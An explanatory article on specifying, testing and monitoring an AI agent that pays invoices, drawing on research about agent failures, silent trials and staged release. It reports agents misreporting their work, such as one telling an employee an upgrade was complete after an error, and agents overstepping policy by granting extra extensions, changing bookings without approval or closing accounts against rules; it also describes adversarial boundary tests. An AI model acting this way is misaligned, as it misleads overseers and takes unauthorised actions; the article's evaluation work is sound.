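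In general, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is more than the cost of the question. If the chance is one in ten and a question costs $2, the break-even point is a mistake that costs $20. The firm could let its agent pay unfamiliar invoices below $20 and list them for a weekly check.

An agent can fail to notice that an invoice is unfamiliar, so the firm shouldn't rely on its judgement alone. Ordinary software can flag a new supplier, changed bank details or an amount far outside the usual range. The payment system should also enforce the fixed limits wherever it can, because an agent may misread its instructions.

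### The invoice specification in full

Here is the firm's specification, with "Supplier A" for the company whose invoices the clerks used to hold until Thursday:

1. *Objective.* Pay suppliers what the firm owes them, by the due date. The firm must not pay for goods it did not keep, and an auditor must be able to see why each payment was right.
2. *Fixed limits.* Never pay before matching and approval. Never pay an invoice twice. Never use changed bank details until a clerk has confirmed them by phone. Never split a charge to avoid the $10,000 approval limit.
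3. *Normal path.* Receive the invoice, match it to the purchase order and delivery note, get approval, post it, and pay it.
4. *Known exceptions.*
   - Goods without a delivery note: ask the warehouse to count them. Above $5,000, get the answer by email.
   - Services: ask the manager who ordered the work whether it is complete.
   - Supplier A: wait for the credit note, deduct it, then pay.
   - Suppliers on the approved split list: charge both budgets in the listed proportions.
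5. *Establish before paying.* Did the firm receive what it is paying for? What does it owe after returns and credits? Which budget pays? Check the records, then ask. Don't assume an answer.
6. *Escalation.* Stop, and send the invoice with the unanswered question to:
   - the duty clerk, if bank details have changed or nobody replies within one working day
   - the finance director, if Supplier A's credit note is not there three working days after the bill
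   - the budget holders, if a new supplier's invoice may need splitting
   - the head of accounts, if nothing above fits. Below $20, pay it and add it to the weekly list.

These instructions are short compared with most skills. Li and colleagues found a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words, in a sample of about 767,000 instruction files. The approved split list is in a separate document so that the budget holders can update it without changing the instructions.

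### An invoice the specification did not foresee

A supplier bills the firm $3,200 for shelving. The price and quantity agree with the purchase order, but there is no delivery note. Under the manager's first version, the agent would have sent the invoice to the head of accounts as unmatched, with no explanation. Under the new one, it should go like this:

1. The agent asks the warehouse to count the shelving, because these are goods without a delivery note.
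2. The warehouse replies that no shelving ever came.
3. The agent still has to establish whether the firm received the goods, so it checks the records. The delivery address on the order is the firm's new showroom.
4. Nothing in the specification covers deliveries to the showroom. The agent leaves the invoice unpaid and asks the head of accounts, "Who can confirm that the shelving reached the showroom?"
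5. The head of accounts names the showroom manager, who confirms the delivery, and the agent pays.

The third step is the least certain. An agent might take the warehouse's answer as final and tell the supplier that the goods never arrived. If it only overlooked the address, it should still stop, because it would have no evidence of delivery. But its question to the head of accounts would be less helpful.

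Li and Zhao's method leads to a better correction than adding a fifth exception for the showroom. Asking the warehouse worked for the paper but not for the shelving because they had different delivery addresses. The firm can therefore change the first exception to "Goods without a delivery note: ask whoever manages the delivery address to count them". This covers the warehouse, the showroom and any site the firm opens later, and it hardly lengthens the specification.

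## Testing the instructions and watching for new variants

The shelving invoice exposed a gap in the specification only after the agent had started work. The firm can find many such gaps sooner by running three checks before it lets the agent work alone. A fourth check continues for as long as the agent does the job.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
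| Replay: the agent handles past cases in a copy of the systems | Missing rules and misread instructions | Facts that were never in the records, and differences between stored and live data | Any breach of a fixed limit, or an unexplained error on a rare kind of case |
| Parallel running: the agent handles live cases beside the staff but cannot act | New file formats, late documents, new kinds of case | The effects of its own actions, and seasonal work | Results clearly worse than in the replay, until someone finds out why |
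| Staged release: the agent acts on one limited class of cases | Rejected payments, unanswered questions, suppliers' reactions | Every class not yet released | One serious error, or more small ones than a limit set in advance |
| Monitoring: the firm compares the agent's event log and records with the specification | Drift and new variants | Errors that follow an outdated specification exactly | A breach of a fixed limit, or a sudden change in how often an exception occurs |

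### Replaying past cases

To replay an invoice, the firm restores a copy of its records as they stood when the invoice arrived. If the copy already contains Supplier A's credit note, the agent can deduct it at once, and the test can't show whether it would have waited. The test invoices also have to be ones the analyst didn't use to write the specification, since exceptions written from March's invoices will work on March's invoices. The analyst should therefore set aside a few recent months of invoices for testing before starting to write.

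Someone also has to answer the agent's questions during a test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes trying out customer-service agents on simulated customers, with made-up replies from the systems they call, to find mistakes before the agents serve real customers. The invoice firm could simulate the warehouse in the same way, including days when nobody picks up the phone. But the simulation will only produce replies that whoever wrote it thought of.

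### Why past decisions are an imperfect answer key

How often the agent did what the clerk did is an imperfect score, because clerks disagree with one another and some of their recorded decisions were mistakes. If a clerk once paid an invoice twice, an agent that refuses the second payment will be marked wrong. The log also contains only the result of what the clerk chose. When a clerk rejected an invoice for missing goods, nobody learned whether the goods would have arrived the next day.

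Perfect agreement is therefore the wrong target. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes testing a smaller replacement for a large model by replaying the large model's recorded decisions. The researchers measured how often the large model agreed with itself when it decided the same cases again, and judged the replacement against that figure. The invoice firm can similarly give 100 old invoices to a second clerk. If the second clerk matches the first on 92, an agent that also matches 92 agrees with the record as often as a colleague would, although its eight differences may cost the firm more.

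An experienced reviewer should judge the cases where the agent and the clerks disagree, without knowing who made which decision. Suppose the agent replays 600 invoices and differs from the clerks on 40. The reviewer prefers the clerk's decision in 14 cases and the agent's in 15, and accepts both in 11. Checking the agent against the log alone would count all 40 differences as its errors, but by the reviewer's judgment it made 14, one fewer than the clerks. The reviewer should also look at perhaps 50 invoices on which the agent and the clerks agreed, because the agent may have copied a bad habit, such as splitting charges to stay under the approval limit.

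### Failures that look finished

An agent can give a convincing account of work it did not do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and four universities, measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote 507 tasks for five fictional businesses, including a retailer, a hotel-booking company and a car insurer. Each task has a starting database, a written policy, a set of tools, and a simulated user who gives some facts only if the agent asks. When the agent finishes, software compares the database with the one correct end state.

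To analyse failures, the researchers used 12 models that had each attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 121,680 trials. The agents failed 79,853 of them. In 67% of those failures, the agent had signalled that the job was done, had used at least one tool that changes records, and had received no error from its last tool call. Someone reading the transcript could easily have passed these runs. The database was wrong in 99% of the failures, often in more than one way:

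| Fault in the final records | Share of failed trials |
|---|---|
| A field held the wrong value | 77.6% |
| The agent made a change it should not have made | 43.3% |
| A required change was missing | 25.4% |

The researchers also gave each failed run one label for its most visible fault. Averaged over 14 models, 79.9% were tool failures, in which the agent hit an error or an empty search and didn't recover. In another 10.3% the agent made a wrong update, in 7.0% it left the user's request unresolved, and in 2.9% it never made the required change. Any run with an unrecovered tool error was labeled a tool failure, whatever else went wrong, so the 79.9% may include runs that also had other faults.

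One agent received an error when it tried to upgrade an employee's access, then told the employee that the upgrade was complete. In another agent's run, every tool call succeeded, but the agent looked up a customer who had already had the maximum of two payment extensions and then gave them a third.

A test therefore has to check the final state of the records. For an invoice, there should be one payment of the right amount, charged to the right budgets, with any credit deducted and nothing else changed. The test also has to check the agent's messages. The researchers scored only the database in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent could pass those tasks while misinforming the customer. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a test of ten models on public-service work, also found that agents wrote documents that contradicted the records.

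Each case needs more than one run. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a task in which company policy required a manager's approval before a change to a $1,450 hotel booking. One model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, so a single test had a one-in-four chance of missing the fault. Average scores don't show this inconsistency. GPT-5.4 passed 65% of all attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 58%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. For payments that nobody reviews, the number of tasks passed on every attempt matters more than the average.

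The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers excluded any with several defensible outcomes, so these failure rates don't predict how often an agent would fail in a particular accounts office. Newer models probably fail less often, but the records still need checking because a failed task can look finished in the transcript.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the firm replays 300 randomly chosen invoices, checks the records, and finds no errors. As with Li and Zhao's estimate for unseen cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 invoices a year. By the rule of three, a shortcut for this calculation, the rate could still be about 3/n after n cases without an error.

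A random sample is also a poor test of anything rare. If a variant affects one invoice in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 follows it. An agent that got that variant wrong every time would usually get a clean result. Rare kinds need samples of their own, drawn from the event log and the interviews:

| Kind of invoice | Cases a year | Expected in a random 300 | Tested separately | Error rate still possible if none fails | Errors a year at that rate |
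|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between budgets | 400 | 12 | 100 | 3% | 12 |
| No delivery note | 300 | 9 | 100 | 3% | 9 |
| Supplier A | 52 | 1.6 | 52 | 6% | 3 |
| Changed bank details | 20 | 0.6 | 20 | 14% | 3 |

Changed bank details, in the last row, come up too rarely for testing to be enough. The firm would need 300 such cases, which would take 15 years to accumulate, to bring the possible error rate down to 1%. It can invent more cases, but those will leave out problems their author didn't think of. A safer answer is to have the payment system block any new bank details until a clerk has confirmed them, so that the protection doesn't depend on the agent's record.

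### Searching for untested boundaries

Replay covers only situations that have already happened. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, describe a method that looks for others by talking to the agent:

1. A language model poses as a customer and holds 12 to 16 conversations with the agent.
2. It labels what the agent did at each turn, such as "request confirmation", and builds a directly-follows graph from the labels.
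3. For points throughout the graph, it writes tests that push the agent to skip a check, for example by asking for an action before giving the details it depends on.
4. It runs each test in a fresh conversation, and a separate judge, also a language model, decides from the text whether the agent passed.

On four customer-service agents, up to 50 of these tests per agent covered an average of 39 to 46 different boundaries. The tests revealed real faults. One agent cancelled an $8,872 flight booking at the customer's request without first asking for confirmation. Another closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, although it had just retrieved the rule against doing so.

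A person still has to check the results. An AI auditor concluded that 81 runs of the boundary tests had found a fault, but the researchers could confirm only 43 by hand. The judge also reads only the conversation, so it can't detect a change to the records that the conversation doesn't mention. When the researchers planted faults, the tests caught an average of 28 out of 32 in the agents' instructions but only 17 out of 29 in their tools. The method's ordinary tests also treat values the agent gave during the first conversations as correct, so an early mistake becomes the expected answer.

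For the invoice agent, a boundary test might be a message claiming that the head of accounts has already approved a bill by phone. The tester would then check the accounts to see whether the agent had paid it.

### Running the agent beside the staff

Stored cases can differ from live ones in unexpected ways. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On past cases held back for testing, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers ran it on new patients for five months, without showing doctors the results, its score fell to 0.50 and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

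The new patients were younger, but correcting for age hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers converted them, the score rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. An invoice agent could have similar trouble if the replay used clean archived files and live invoices arrive as photographs.

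During parallel running, the agent prepares each decision but can't pay or contact anyone. The clerks shouldn't see its answers, or they may start to copy them. Such a trial has no standard length. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and lack clear guidance. A one-month trial covering 800 invoices should include about 32 splits and 24 missing delivery notes. But there is a one-in-five chance that no supplier changes its bank details that month, and a trial in May would miss the year-end.

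### Releasing it one class at a time

The invoice firm might start with goods that cost under $500, come from an established supplier and have a delivery note. It should set the pass mark before it sees any results, as Utah did for the company Legion's AI system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the system passes if the physician agrees with it on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with a pass mark of more than 99%. Monthly random samples follow.

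These marks are looser than they sound. The system could pass the first stage with four disagreements and still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. It could pass the second stage with nine and have a true rate of about 1.6%. A percentage also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic grades each disagreement by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate" in roughly the first three months.

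The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) nevertheless called for that pilot to be suspended immediately, partly because nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal. Reviewing each case limits the harm, but people who know the work, such as the clerks in the invoice firm, may still object to what the test measures, and it is better to hear their objections before the release.

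Staged release also relies on reviewers staying alert. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 74% of the deployed agents it studied depended mainly on human evaluation. The firm can test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately wrong payments to the queue and blocking them from going out. If a clerk approves three out of five, the clerk's approval of the other 245 is weak evidence that those payments are correct.

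### What past records can justify

An agent may eventually propose something the clerks never did, such as paying Supplier A early in return for a discount. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), a research agenda, argues that a model of past behaviour doesn't by itself justify an action. The paper would require each proposal to come with its predicted consequences, the strength of the evidence, the privacy and authority conditions under which it is allowed, and a record that others can audit. The evidence might be only a pattern in old cases, an estimate adjusted for other differences between cases, or the result of deliberately trying the action.

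The agent could then act, wait for more evidence, ask for approval or refuse, and a good test would give credit for any of these when it was right. The firm's six early payments to Supplier A, four of them overpaid, are a reason for the agent to ask but not to decide, because they are only a pattern in old cases. The agenda reports no experiments, so it is useful as a list of what to require before widening an agent's permissions.

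### After the release

Each month the firm can run conformance checking on the agent's event log and estimate coverage again. It should also count the known exceptions. With 400 splits a year, a normal month has about 33. If splits come at random, fewer than 20 would occur in under 1% of months, so a count that low means the work has changed or the agent has stopped recognising splits.

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still make errors. If the approved split list is out of date, for example, it will charge the wrong budgets. Only someone with information from outside the log can catch this, so the budget holders should confirm the list every quarter. A supplier's complaint should count as evidence of a possible problem with the specification as well as with that invoice.

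Yang and colleagues warn that once agents influence the work, people adapt to them, and the next log no longer resembles the one the designers learned from. After a year, most of the invoice firm's log will be the agent's decisions. An analyst who mines it for unwritten practices will find the agent's habits, including its mistakes. Coverage may even rise, simply because an agent varies less than four clerks. So the firm should mark every entry with who made it, and keep the log from before the handover.

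Meanwhile, the people who knew the exceptions leave or forget them, as happened when Canada dispersed its pay advisors. Suppose each clerk has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. A fact that only one clerk knows then has a 49% chance of being lost within three years. If two clerks know it, the chance is 24%. The duty clerk who receives the agent's questions may therefore no longer know the answers.

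One remedy is to have clerks keep handling about 200 randomly chosen invoices a year (roughly four a week), plus some of each rare kind, without seeing the agent's answer. This keeps the clerks in practice, gives the firm new human decisions to compare with the agent's, and may reveal new workarounds.

### Who owns the updates

There is little evidence on how best to organise this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in hospitals, found many calls for clear ownership but few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. *AURA* (2026) offers a workable example from software teams. It describes agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software, with a named person responsible for every change that ships. Engineers keep old versions of each prompt so they can restore them, and test prompts against past results before upgrading the model.

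In the invoice firm, the finance director should own the specification, because its rules bind several departments. The head of accounts can own the daily monitoring and should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone. Each change needs a named author, a reason, a date, and a replay of the ordinary sample and every rare kind of case. The firm should repeat this replay when the software company replaces the underlying model, even if the instructions haven't changed.
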